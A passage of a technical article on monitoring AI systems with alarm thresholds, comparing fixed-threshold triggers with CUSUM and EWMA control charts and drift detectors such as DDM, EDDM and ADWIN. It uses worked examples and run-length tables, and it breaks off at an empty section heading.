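# Fixed-threshold triggers and slow-developing anomalies in AI systems

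## What a fixed trigger is and how a detector is judged

A fixed-threshold trigger is a rule that raises an alarm when a single reading of a monitored quantity passes a preset level. Household smoke alarms and most industrial alarms work this way. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes comparison with a constant "trip point" as the most common way to detect an alarm state. In one of its examples, the drum level at a large thermal power plant in Shandong, China, is read every second, and an alarm goes off whenever the level is above 100 millimetres.

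The operator of an AI system can apply the same rule to the share of answers that fail an automatic check or to the number of complaints per hour. The rule needs few resources, and anyone can see why it fired. Any weakness should show on problems that build up slowly or stay small, because then no single reading looks very different from an ordinary one. Process engineers have long studied how serious that weakness is and whether a detector that learns what normal behaviour looks like avoids it, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

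### Signal, score and rule

Any monitor has three parts. The signal is whatever the monitor records, such as a temperature, a line in a computer log, or the text of a conversation. The score is a number, computed from the signal, that measures how unusual the signal is. The rule turns scores into alarms. In the drum-level example, the score is the reading itself, so the score is easy to overlook.

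A learned detector replaces the score and leaves the rule where it was. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025), a system for spotting intrusions on a computer, shows the usual arrangement. Its score comes from an isolation forest, a model that gives higher numbers to inputs that are more likely to be anomalous. The developers run purely normal data through the system, take the mean and standard deviation of the resulting scores, and fix the threshold two standard deviations above the mean. That normal data is the baseline. (If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal inputs would land above the line.)

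*$K^4$* (2025), which scores entries in computer logs, states that scores "must be binarized to trigger decisions". The simplest option it gives is to flag anything above the 95th percentile of the training scores, which means accepting that one normal entry in twenty will be flagged. Another is to assume a shape for the score distribution and set the threshold from its tail. Many earlier methods tuned the threshold on labelled faults, which real deployments seldom have. *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection* (2024) compares methods on power-grid measurements and applies the same thresholding step to scores from an isolation forest and from an ordinary control-chart formula.

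So learning the score does not remove the threshold, but it can move normal and faulty scores further apart, which may help a great deal. A plain fixed threshold would work well with a learned score that responds strongly to the early stage of a slow fault. But the original problem remains if the learned score rates each reading on its own and rates a slightly bad one as slightly unusual.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) separates metrics that evaluate the score alone from metrics that evaluate the score together with its threshold. The area under the ROC curve, a popular metric of the first kind, summarises performance over every possible threshold. A deployed trigger has only one threshold, so a detector can have a good published result on this metric and still perform poorly at that threshold.

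### Steps, ramps and small lasting shifts

A step is a sudden change to a new lasting level. A ramp is a steady change over time. A small lasting shift is a step that is small compared with the ordinary scatter of the readings, so most readings after the change could have come from before it.

Process engineers call a fault abrupt if it starts suddenly and incipient if it grows slowly. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* adds intermittent faults, which come and go. It also separates faults that add an offset to a reading, as a badly calibrated sensor does, from faults that change a parameter inside the process. This distinction matters for slow problems because the effect of a parameter fault is multiplied by another variable, so even a sizeable fault can leave little trace while that variable stays near zero.

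In *A survey and classification of incipient fault diagnosis approaches*, Safaeipour, Forouzanfar and Casavola (2021) describe incipient faults as usually unnoticeable in their early stages. They warn that if the monitoring system ignores the faults at that point, they may stay undetectable until the damage is severe.

Judging a trigger involves checking whether it fires for each shape of change and, if so, how late. A step that carries the readings well past the threshold sets off an alarm almost at once. A ramp that keeps climbing sets one off eventually. A small lasting shift may leave the readings below the threshold, so the trigger never fires.

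"Never fires" is not quite literal, because real readings scatter. If the scatter is normally distributed, any process will cross any threshold if it runs for long enough, even a process with nothing wrong. Conversely, *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (2020) notes that with normally distributed data no fault is certain to be detected. In practice, there is no alarm when the score has a ceiling below the threshold or when the readings end before the score crosses it. An alarm that comes after the harm is complete might as well count as none. In all other cases the alarm is late, by anything from two readings to a hundred thousand.

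### Four measures of a detector

*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) judges an alarm by three measures: false alarms, which go off when nothing is wrong; missed alarms, which fail to go off during a fault; and detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. A fourth common measure is the average run length (ARL), which *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar, 2026) defines as the average number of observations required to signal. A good detector has a long ARL while the process is unchanged and a short one after a change.

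Two detectors with the same stated false-alarm rate can behave very differently if one rate is per reading and the other is per monitoring period. Suppose a trigger has a 0.1% chance of firing on each normal reading, and the readings are independent. Its ARL on an unchanged process is then 1,000 readings, and a stream of 50 readings has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Forcina and colleagues note that some statistical tests for change limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, whereas control charts usually aim at a chosen ARL.

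Missed detection has the same ambiguity. A trigger can miss 98% of the readings that a fault produces and still catch the fault if it lasts long enough. The high miss rate per reading then delays detection.

### Why thresholds sit high

Suppose a service handles one million sessions a day and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session, which produces 1,000 false alarms a day. If a fault affects ten sessions a day and the detector catches eight of them, the operator receives 1,008 alarms, of which 8, or about 0.8%, are real. Catching all ten would raise that share only to about 1%. When faults are rare, almost all the possible improvement in this share comes from cutting false alarms.

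Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. Under assumptions he considered reasonable, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector's performance, and the rate needed to make alarms believable may be too low to achieve in some cases.

Industrial control rooms show the effect of too many alarms. Wang and colleagues cite a guideline of at most 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. One generating unit at the Shandong plant averaged 119 every ten minutes during March 2014. A single badly placed trip point can produce many alarms. Measurement noise set off an alarm on the spread between 54 temperature sensors 105 times in one hour, never for longer than two seconds. Operators learn to ignore alarms like these (the "cry wolf" effect) and miss real ones among them. In the 10.7 minutes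 before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 different alarms.

So people raise thresholds, often to match the number of staff free to investigate. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) mentions this practice and lists being able to adjust the cutoff this way as an advantage of scores.

Raising the threshold is a sensible response to too many false alarms, but it reduces the detection of small faults proportionally much more than that of large ones. Suppose the scores of normal sessions follow a bell curve, with thresholds and shifts measured in standard deviations of that curve. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 requires a threshold of 3.09. Reducing the rate to one in 100,000, which would leave the service above with ten false alarms a day, requires a threshold of 4.26. If a fault shifts the score by 4 standard deviations, the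 detector now catches four of the ten bad sessions instead of eight, and more than a quarter of all alarms are real. If a fault shifts the score by 1 standard deviation, the chance of an alarm per session drops from 1.8% to 0.05%, a factor of about 33.

### How process engineers analyse an alarm threshold

The standard analysis starts from two curves that show how the readings are distributed when the process is healthy and when it is faulty. The curves nearly always overlap, and the threshold is a vertical line somewhere in the overlap. The area under the healthy curve beyond the line is the false-alarm rate, and the area under the faulty curve short of the line is the missed-alarm rate. Moving the line lowers one rate and raises the other.

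Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, do this for the flow into a tank. They split the recorded data at a change point into fault-free and faulty parts and fit a curve to each. The faulty part needs a mixture of several bell curves, since the fault does not look the same throughout. The best threshold for the pair comes out at 16.75. (Their system then goes on to adjust the threshold as recent data moves, which brings difficulties of its own if the movement is the fault.)

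The same two curves also give the delay. Adnan and colleagues write $q_2$ for the probability that a faulty reading exceeds the threshold and $q_1 = 1 - q_2$ for the probability that it does not. The alarm comes exactly $z$ readings late when $z$ faulty readings in a row do not exceed the threshold and the next one does, which has probability $q_1^z q_2$. Averaging over $z$ gives a mean delay of $q_1/q_2$ readings. The ARL under the fault is $1/q_2$, one more than the mean delay, because it includes the reading that raises the alarm.

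That formula is enough to work out what the two thresholds above do to steps of different sizes, again with bell-curve scatter that the fault leaves unchanged:

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Mean delay, threshold 3.09 | Mean delay, threshold 4.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 readings | 1.5 readings |
| 2 | 6 readings | 84 readings |
| 1 | 54 readings | about 1,800 readings |
| 0.5 | about 210 readings | about 12,000 readings |
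| none (false alarm) | about 1,000 readings | about 100,000 readings |

Fixed triggers work well in the case shown in the top row. For the lower rows, whether a delay is tolerable depends on how long the stream lasts. In a session of only 50 readings, the stricter threshold has less than a 3% chance of catching a shift of 1 standard deviation, so a delay of 1,800 readings means that most such sessions end without an alarm.

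A common remedy for nuisance alarms, the delay-timer, makes this worse unless the engineer also adjusts the threshold. A delay-timer sets off the alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed the threshold. Adnan and colleagues rate it as very effective against false alarms and calculate the delay it adds. For a large fault, it adds a few readings. For a shift of 1 standard deviation at the 3.09 threshold, each reading has a 1.8% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the average wait for three in a row is over 160,000 readings. An engineer would lower the threshold in that case, which would remove part of the added delay.

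All of this treats the faulty curve as fixed, which is right for abrupt faults, the kind Asaadi and colleagues say their design is for. With an incipient fault, the faulty curve starts out matching the healthy one and gradually moves away from it, so the missed-alarm rate starts close to 100% and falls with time, and a single number can't describe it. *Assessment of alarm systems for mixture processes and intermittent faults* (2022), by Asaadi, Izadi and colleagues, introduced a missed-alarm rate that varies with time for intermittent faults. Yang and Zhao, two engineers at the University of Alberta, come closer to the slow case. They look for any drift in the mean of a random walk, test it against a boundary that follows a square-root curve, and derive the whole distribution of the delay because they consider averages such as the ARL too coarse.

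Letting $q_2$ grow from reading to reading gives a rough model of a ramp. With the threshold of 4.26 and a mean that climbs by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, half of the streams raise an alarm within about 220 readings, by which time the mean has moved 2.2 standard deviations. If the ramp is ten times slower, half raise an alarm within about 1,440 readings, by which time the mean has moved only 1.4 standard deviations. The slower ramp sets off the alarm at a smaller deviation because the scatter has more chances to cross the threshold at each level of the mean. The slower ramp is therefore safer if the danger is that the mean reaches some critical level. But if every slightly wrong output does a little damage, the total deviation up to the alarm matters, and it is more than four times as large for the slower ramp.

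These figures assume that successive readings are independent, as Adnan and colleagues state. In real systems, successive readings tend to be similar, so a thousand of them give fewer than a thousand separate chances to cross the threshold, and the true delays are usually longer.

The calculation also shows that the trigger is slow because it treats a reading just below the threshold the same as an ordinary one and carries nothing over to the next reading. Detectors with a memory, such as CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts, combine evidence from successive readings. Forcina and colleagues give their chart a memory so that it can pick up small, persistent changes that a method using only the current observation might miss.

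## Factory control charts: single readings against accumulated evidence

Statistical change detection began in factories, with the control charts that Walter Shewhart published in 1931. His charts plot readings from a production process in order, with a centre line at the target value and limits three standard deviations above and below it. An inspector looks for a cause whenever a reading falls outside the limits, so the chart is a fixed-threshold trigger with one threshold for high readings and another for low ones.

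Two later charts take earlier readings into account, which such a trigger does not. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954, and S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. Statisticians have since worked out run lengths for all three charts in detail, so we can quantify how much using earlier readings helps.

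### Shewhart's chart and the normal curve

Write $y_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma$ for the distance of reading $x_t$ from the target $\mu_0$, in standard deviations. Shewhart's rule is to raise an alarm when $|y_t| > 3$. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve whose mean has moved up by $\delta$ standard deviations, the chance of an alarm on any one reading is

$$p(\delta) = \Phi(\delta - 3) + \Phi(-\delta - 3)$$

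where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The ARL is $1/p$.

With no shift, each tail has a probability of 0.00135, so $p$ is 0.0027 and the ARL is about 370 readings. A shift of 0.5 raises the upper tail probability to 0.00621 and reduces the lower one to 0.00023, so the ARL is 155. For a shift of 1, the upper tail probability is 0.02275, the lower one is negligible, and the ARL is 44. A shift of 3 puts the new mean on the upper limit, so half of all readings fall beyond it and the ARL is 2.

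### CUSUM, worked by hand

A CUSUM that watches for a rise keeps one running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k)$$

The total $C_t$ starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold $h$. A small constant $k$, called the allowance, is subtracted from every reading so that the total keeps dropping back to zero while the process is unchanged. If the mean rises by more than $k$ and stays there, the total climbs. A mirror-image total detects a fall in the mean.

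*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a good example. The target is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, and after the seventh reading the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. Here is the total with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, from readings rounded to two decimals:

| Reading | $y_t$ | $y_t - 0.5$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
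| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.99 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.92 |

The total passes 5 on reading 12, the fifth after the change. Shewhart's chart raises no alarm on any of the example's fifteen readings. The highest is number 4, from before the change. The evidence of the change is the unbroken run of fairly high readings from number 8 onwards, none of which is remarkable alone.

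The average of all readings since the total was last zero also gives a rough estimate of the new mean. Here that average is 55.2, while the true new mean is about 56.5. The estimate is low because the total was last zero at reading 1, so the average includes six readings from before the change. Using the same zero to date the start of the fault would put it six readings too early.

### EWMA

The EWMA replaces the total with a running average:

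$$z_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the chart uses only the latest reading and is the same as Shewhart's. Once the chart has run for a while, its limits are $\pm L\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, where the engineer chooses the multiplier $L$ to get the desired ARL. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, the limits are only 0.98 standard deviations from the target, because averaging cancels most of the scatter. On the readings above, this chart signals on reading 10, two readings before the CUSUM, but over many runs the two perform almost alike.

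### What the memory gains on a step

The chapter tabulates ARLs for all three charts, each with limits on both sides, and SAS, a statistics software company, publishes the same CUSUM values:

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart, three sigma | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
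| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and still finds the two small shifts about four times as fast. The gain is larger when the false-alarm rates are equal. Widening Shewhart's limits to about 3.07 standard deviations matches the CUSUM's average of 465 readings between false alarms, but raises his chart's ARLs for the small shifts to about 189 and 52, five times those of the CUSUM.

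Most of the CUSUM column follows from the formula. With a shift of 1, the total rises by a net half a standard deviation per reading, so it reaches 5 after about ten readings. A shift of 0.5 only cancels the allowance, so the total moves up and down at random until the scatter carries it over the threshold. Even a shift of 0.25, which is smaller than the allowance, lowers the ARL from 465 to 139, because the total falls back more slowly. The same shift lowers the ARL of Shewhart's chart only from 370 to 281.

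Shewhart's chart detects large shifts faster than the CUSUM, because a CUSUM that stands at zero can raise an alarm on a single reading only if that reading is more than 5.5 standard deviations above target. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* puts the crossover at a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations. At a shift of 3 standard deviations, the CUSUM is only about half a reading slower. The EWMA with $\lambda = 0.4$ matches Shewhart's chart on false alarms and is at least as fast in every row of the table.

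### A mean that climbs slowly

These run lengths are for step changes. Bissell (1984) pointed out in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* that run lengths for step changes were already well documented, but the faults these charts have to find may develop gradually.

Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, and the operator cares only about rises, so the trigger has a single threshold at 3 standard deviations above target. If the readings had no scatter, the first alarm would come at reading 301. With scatter, the chance of no alarm by reading $n$ is the product of $\Phi(3 - 0.01t)$ for $t$ from 1 to $n$. It drops below one half at reading 94, when the mean is 0.94 standard deviations above target.

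Without scatter, the CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and threshold 5 stays at zero for the first 50 readings, because the ramp does not exceed the allowance. The excess is then 0.01, 0.02, and so on, so after $m$ further readings the total is $0.01 \times m(m+1)/2$. This first exceeds 5 at $m = 32$, or reading 82.

Comparing the trigger's alarm at reading 94 with the CUSUM's at reading 82 understates the CUSUM's advantage, because only the trigger's figure includes the effect of scatter. Scatter brought the trigger's alarm forward from reading 301, and it brings the CUSUM's forward as well. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, software documentation that reproduces published values, lists an average of 61.8 readings before the alarm for this ramp, with an allowance of 0.5 and a slightly higher threshold of 5.62.

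A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8 can be compared with a one-sided three-sigma trigger because their false-alarm rates are nearly the same. On an unchanged process, the CUSUM's one-sided ARL is 737 in the SAS table, and the trigger's is 741. The CUSUM column below comes from a 1992 paper by F. F. Gan, as reported by Knoth. The trigger column is calculated from the product above, with the ramp starting after the first reading, as in Gan's figures.

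| Rise per reading (standard deviations) | ARL, three-sigma trigger | ARL, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 323 | 187 |
| 0.01 | about 93 | 52 |
| 0.1 | about 19 | 15 |
| 1 | about 4.3 | 5.2 |

At 0.01 per reading, the CUSUM cuts the wait by about 40 readings, or a little under half. On a step of 1 standard deviation, the same CUSUM cuts the wait by about three quarters, from 44 readings to 11.

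The proportional gain is smaller for a ramp because the early readings contain little evidence to accumulate, which delays both detectors. By the time the CUSUM has useful evidence to add up, the rising mean has also increased the trigger's chance of firing, from 0.14% per reading at the start to about 2% at reading 94. After a step, the CUSUM receives full-sized evidence from the first reading, while the trigger's chance of firing stays constant.

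How quickly a CUSUM detects a ramp also depends on its allowance. Knoth also reproduces results by Zou and colleagues from 2009 for three CUSUMs, each set to give a false alarm about every 1,730 readings. On the ramp of 0.01, the ARL is 57 with an allowance of 0.25, 62 with 0.5 and 69 with 0.75. A single-reading trigger with the same false-alarm rate would average about 115. A small allowance lets the total start climbing earlier, but it also needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, which delays detection if the fault grows fast. On a ramp of 0.1 per reading, the order is reversed, with averages of 15.4, 14.7 and 14.2. On a very slow ramp of 0.0005, the average ranges from 345 readings with the smallest allowance to 470 with the largest. An engineer therefore has to guess how steep the ramp will be to choose the best allowance.

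EWMA charts are also sensitive to their settings. R Documentation's *xDewma.arl* gives Gan's figures for three EWMA charts, each averaging 500 readings between false alarms. On the ramp of 0.01, the slowest chart takes an average of about 82 readings to raise an alarm, and the fastest takes about 52.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No other rule with a memory can detect steps much better than the CUSUM, in a precise sense that Gary Lorden set out in 1971. He considered every detection rule whose ARL on an unchanged process is at least $\gamma$, the smallest acceptable value. He judged each rule by its expected delay after a change, in the worst case over every time at which the change could start and every sequence of readings that could have come before. His problem was to find the rule that makes this worst-case delay as small as possible.

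*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first optimality result of this kind, that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal to first order as $\gamma$ grows. This means the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best achievable delay tends to 1 as false alarms become rarer. The result doesn't establish how good the CUSUM is at the false-alarm rates people actually use. George Moustakides proved exact optimality in 1986, and according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), his proof holds for every $\gamma$ of at least 1.

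The theorem assumes independent readings, one distribution before the change and another after it, both known exactly, and a change that is sudden and permanent. The CUSUM in the theorem adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the "after" distribution explains a reading than the "before" distribution does. For a bell curve whose mean moves up by $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio of a reading is

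$$\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)} = \delta\left(y - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

so the right allowance is half the shift. This is where the usual setting of 0.5 comes from: it is the exact optimum for a shift of 1 standard deviation. For any other shift the chart may be good, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Nor does it cover a ramp, where the distribution after the change is different at every reading.

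Moustakides's optimality result for the CUSUM uses Lorden's criterion, which takes the worst possible history before the change. It doesn't guarantee the shortest ARL for charts that start fresh at the moment of the change. In the table of steps above, which uses fresh starts, the EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ has an ARL of 10.36 at a shift of 1, against 10.38 for the CUSUM, with equal false-alarm ARLs. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, therefore slightly overstates the result by describing the chart with $k = \delta/2$ as having the shortest ARL for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm ARL. History matters because an EWMA may be well below target when the mean rises and then has to climb back, whereas a CUSUM can't be lower than zero.

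Other researchers have relaxed the conditions, with less precise results. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Moshe Pollak's milder criterion, which keeps the worst case over starting times but averages over the earlier readings. *Change, dependence, and discovery* reports that Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that, for dependent readings, the CUSUM stays asymptotically optimal to first order under some regularity conditions. The likelihood ratios in that version account for the dependence, so the result does not justify using the plain chart on correlated data.

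### Where the single-reading rule is the better choice

Shewhart's rule is also optimal under a different goal, where a detection counts only if the alarm comes on the first reading after the change. In *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, Moustakides (2014) shows that the best rule for this goal, with the same limit on false alarms, compares the likelihood ratio of the current reading with a constant. For a known upward shift in a bell curve, this is the same as a threshold on the reading itself.

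This result holds for a shift of any size. Even for a shift of 1 standard deviation, no other rule with the same false-alarm ARL has a better guaranteed chance of catching the change at once, though that chance is only about 2.3% with a one-sided limit at 3 standard deviations. So if all the harm happens on the first bad reading, accumulating evidence from earlier readings does not help.

Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, allow the alarm to come anywhere within a fixed number of readings after the change. When this window is two or more readings long, the rule with the best average chance of success has to use recent readings as well as the current one. It combines the evidence for every point in the window at which the change could have begun, and its threshold depends on the recent history. With a window of one reading, it reduces to Shewhart's rule.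 They assume independent readings and known distributions, as the CUSUM theorem does, and their exact result is for an average over possible changes. For the worst case with a window of two or more, they prove only an upper limit on what any rule could achieve.

Moustakides shows that for a large enough shift the optimal CUSUM is the same as Shewhart's rule, so the choice between them is unimportant. With a shift of 6.18 standard deviations, the two coincide for any false-alarm average run length (ARL) up to 1,000 readings, and the expected delay is at worst 1.001 readings. With a shift of 1 standard deviation, by his formula they coincide only if the operator accepts a false alarm about every three readings.

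*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) says that CUSUM and EWMA charts were not widely used because they are harder to work with than Shewhart charts, which are very easy to design and interpret. An auditor can check a Shewhart alarm by looking at one reading, but checking a CUSUM alarm requires every reading since the total was last zero, along with the allowance and baseline used to calculate that total.

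The baseline needs particular care because an accumulating detector also accumulates any error in it. If an engineer sets the target a quarter of a standard deviation too low, the mistake has the same effect on the chart as a lasting shift of that size. The CUSUM's false-alarm ARL falls from 465 to 139, while the Shewhart chart's falls only from 370 to 281. The engineer can't tell from the alarm alone whether the process has shifted or the target was wrong.

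### Run rules and combined charts

Factories had a cheaper way to add some memory, which was to keep Shewhart's chart and watch for suspicious patterns inside the limits. Knoth, in *xshewhartrunsrules.arl*, lists the classic rules:

- two of three readings beyond two standard deviations on the same side
- four of five beyond one standard deviation on the same side
- eight in a row on the same side of the centre line

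These rules do well on the textbook's fifteen readings. The four-of-five rule fires on reading 11, one reading before the CUSUM, and the eight-in-a-row rule fires on reading 14.

The extra rules also cause more false alarms. On an unchanged process, each reading is as likely to be above the centre line as below it, so a run of eight on one side is as likely as eight matching coin tosses in a row. The average wait for such a run is $2^8 - 1 = 255$ readings. The eight-in-a-row rule therefore fires by chance more often than the three-sigma limits do, and the two together give a false alarm about every 150 readings. Each further rule shortens that interval.

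An engineer can widen all the limits to restore the lost average run length (ARL), which reduces the advantage of run rules but does not eliminate it. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules* proposes two variants that beat the plain chart for shifts of up to 2.6 standard deviations. *Run length comparisons of Shewhart X charts* found that run rules did better than plain charts for small shifts and small trends and slightly worse for large shifts. It also found that plain charts did almost as well as Shewhart charts that used tests designed specifically for those shifts and trends, which surprised the author.

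A tidier arrangement is to run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM on the same readings and respond to an alarm from either. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes this as common practice, since each chart is good at detecting shifts that the other detects poorly. The false alarms of the two charts add up, so with the standard settings the ARL on an unchanged process drops to a little over 200. But the Shewhart chart is needed only for large shifts, so its limits can be much wider. With limits at four standard deviations, it gives a false alarm about once in 16,000 readings, and the pair averages about 450 readings between false alarms, hardly fewer than the CUSUM alone. If the mean then jumps by 5 standard deviations, the pair has an 84% chance of an alarm on the first reading, compared with 31% for a CUSUM that starts from zero.

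### Correlated readings

All the run lengths so far are for independent readings. Correlation between successive readings hurts accumulating detectors most, because they treat a run of high readings as evidence of a change.

If half of each reading's deviation from target carries over to the next, the variance of a long sum of readings is three times what it would be if they were independent. By a rough random-walk approximation, the one-sided CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and threshold 5 then runs for an average of a few dozen readings before a false alarm, down from about 930.

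The plain three-sigma trigger holds up better if its standard deviation is right, but often it isn't. Engineers commonly estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring readings, and correlation makes those differences smaller. With the same carry-over of one half, the estimate is 71% of the true value, so the "three-sigma" limits sit at 2.1 true standard deviations and about one normal reading in thirty falls outside them. castlaboratory's *ARL by Monte Carlo simulation*, a guide to charting software, warns that the textbook figure of 370 overstates how rare false alarms are when the data are correlated, skewed or heavy-tailed.

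Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, explain that correlation between readings can cause too many false alarms on an EWMA chart or mask a real drift. They recommend the common remedy of fitting a model that forecasts each reading from earlier ones and charting the forecast errors, which are roughly uncorrelated.

This remedy can do more harm than good when a fault develops slowly. If the forecast is an EWMA of past readings, it trails a steady upward ramp by a constant distance, equal to the rise per reading divided by $\lambda$. With a rise of 0.01 standard deviations per reading and $\lambda = 0.2$, the mean forecast error is 0.05 standard deviations, however far the process has moved. A three-sigma limit on those errors therefore fires about as often as it would with no ramp. Louw and colleagues count sensitivity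 to gradual drift among the strengths of a chart of this type, but they evaluate it only on moderate and large drifts.

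## Drift detectors on data streams and baselines that move

The forecast in that remedy is a baseline that follows the process. Many monitors for machine-learning models also use such a baseline, because the data a deployed model receives change constantly, mostly for harmless reasons. Researchers in this field study concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. It occurs in spam filtering, for example, when spammers change their wording.

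Many drift detectors watch the model's error rate, so they need the correct answer soon after each prediction. Others compare recent inputs with older ones, which needs no answers but also picks up harmless changes. Lu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* that the data may already have changed while the error rate stays constant, and they watch the model's uncertainty about its predictions instead.

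### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After $i$ examples, the model has been wrong on a share $p_i$ of them, and the standard deviation of that share is $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. DDM stores the values $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 2s_{min}$$

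and declares drift when the multiplier reaches 3. A new model then learns from the examples since the warning and replaces the old one. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 examples. Then $s_{min}$ is 0.0095 and the drift level is 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm comes after about 240 more examples, ignoring random variation. If the same jump comes after 10,000 stable examples instead, the drift level is lower, at 0.109, but the alarm takes about 640 examples because the longer history dilutes the new errors.

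Dilution matters more when the error rate climbs slowly. If the same 1,000 stable examples are followed by a climb of one percentage point per 1,000 examples, DDM keeps storing new minima for roughly the first 465 examples of the climb, because $s_i$ shrinks faster than $p_i$ grows. The baseline therefore includes some of the drift. The alarm comes about 4,850 examples into the climb, when the current error rate is nearly 15% but the running average is only 12%.

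Gama and colleagues included one gradual problem, CIRCLES, in which the model has to tell points inside a circle from points outside it while the circle moves and grows in four stages. DDM lowered a decision tree's final error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. It did not improve the perceptron, the simplest of the three models. On SINE1, an abrupt problem in which the correct answers are reversed, DDM lowered the neural network's error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%.

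### EDDM

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) aims to catch gradual changes sooner. It measures the number of examples between one error and the next. As scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* describes, the detector keeps a running average $p'_i$ of this distance, its standard deviation $s'_i$, and the largest values so far. It then computes

$$\frac{p'_i + 2s'_i}{p'_{max} + 2s'_{max}}$$

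and issues a warning below 0.95 and a drift alarm below 0.9. When errors become more frequent, the distances shrink and the ratio falls.

If a model is wrong at random on 10% of examples, the average distance between errors is 10 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. The ratio falls below 0.9 once the distances correspond to an error rate of about 11.1%, a much smaller rise than DDM needed above. But EDDM uses the same limit however few errors it has seen. After 100 errors, the average distance has a standard error of about 9.5%, so chance alone can easily produce a 10% drop from the highest value so far. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) rates EDDM above DDM for changes of moderate pace and below it for sudden ones, and warns that noise makes EDDM prone to false positives.

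### ADWIN

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. ADWIN keeps a window of recent readings and lets it grow while nothing changes. It tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part of $n_0$ readings and a newer part of $n_1$, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

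it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The constant $\delta$ limits the chance of a false cut at each step.

With $\delta = 0.002$, two halves of 1,000 examples each have to differ by about 12 percentage points, and two halves of 10,000 each by about 4. On the slow climb above, this formula gives an alarm after about 10,200 examples, when the error rate has doubled to 20%. That is more than twice DDM's delay. A tighter formula that uses the variance of the readings shortens the delay to a little over 8,000 examples. The longer delay comes from keeping false cuts under a proven limit, which DDM does not have.

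ADWIN eventually detects every steady climb, because as its window grows, the difference between the window's halves grows and the difference needed for an alarm shrinks. However, each alarm discards the oldest readings, so the next comparison starts from data that have already drifted.

### Delays and false alarms on gradual drift

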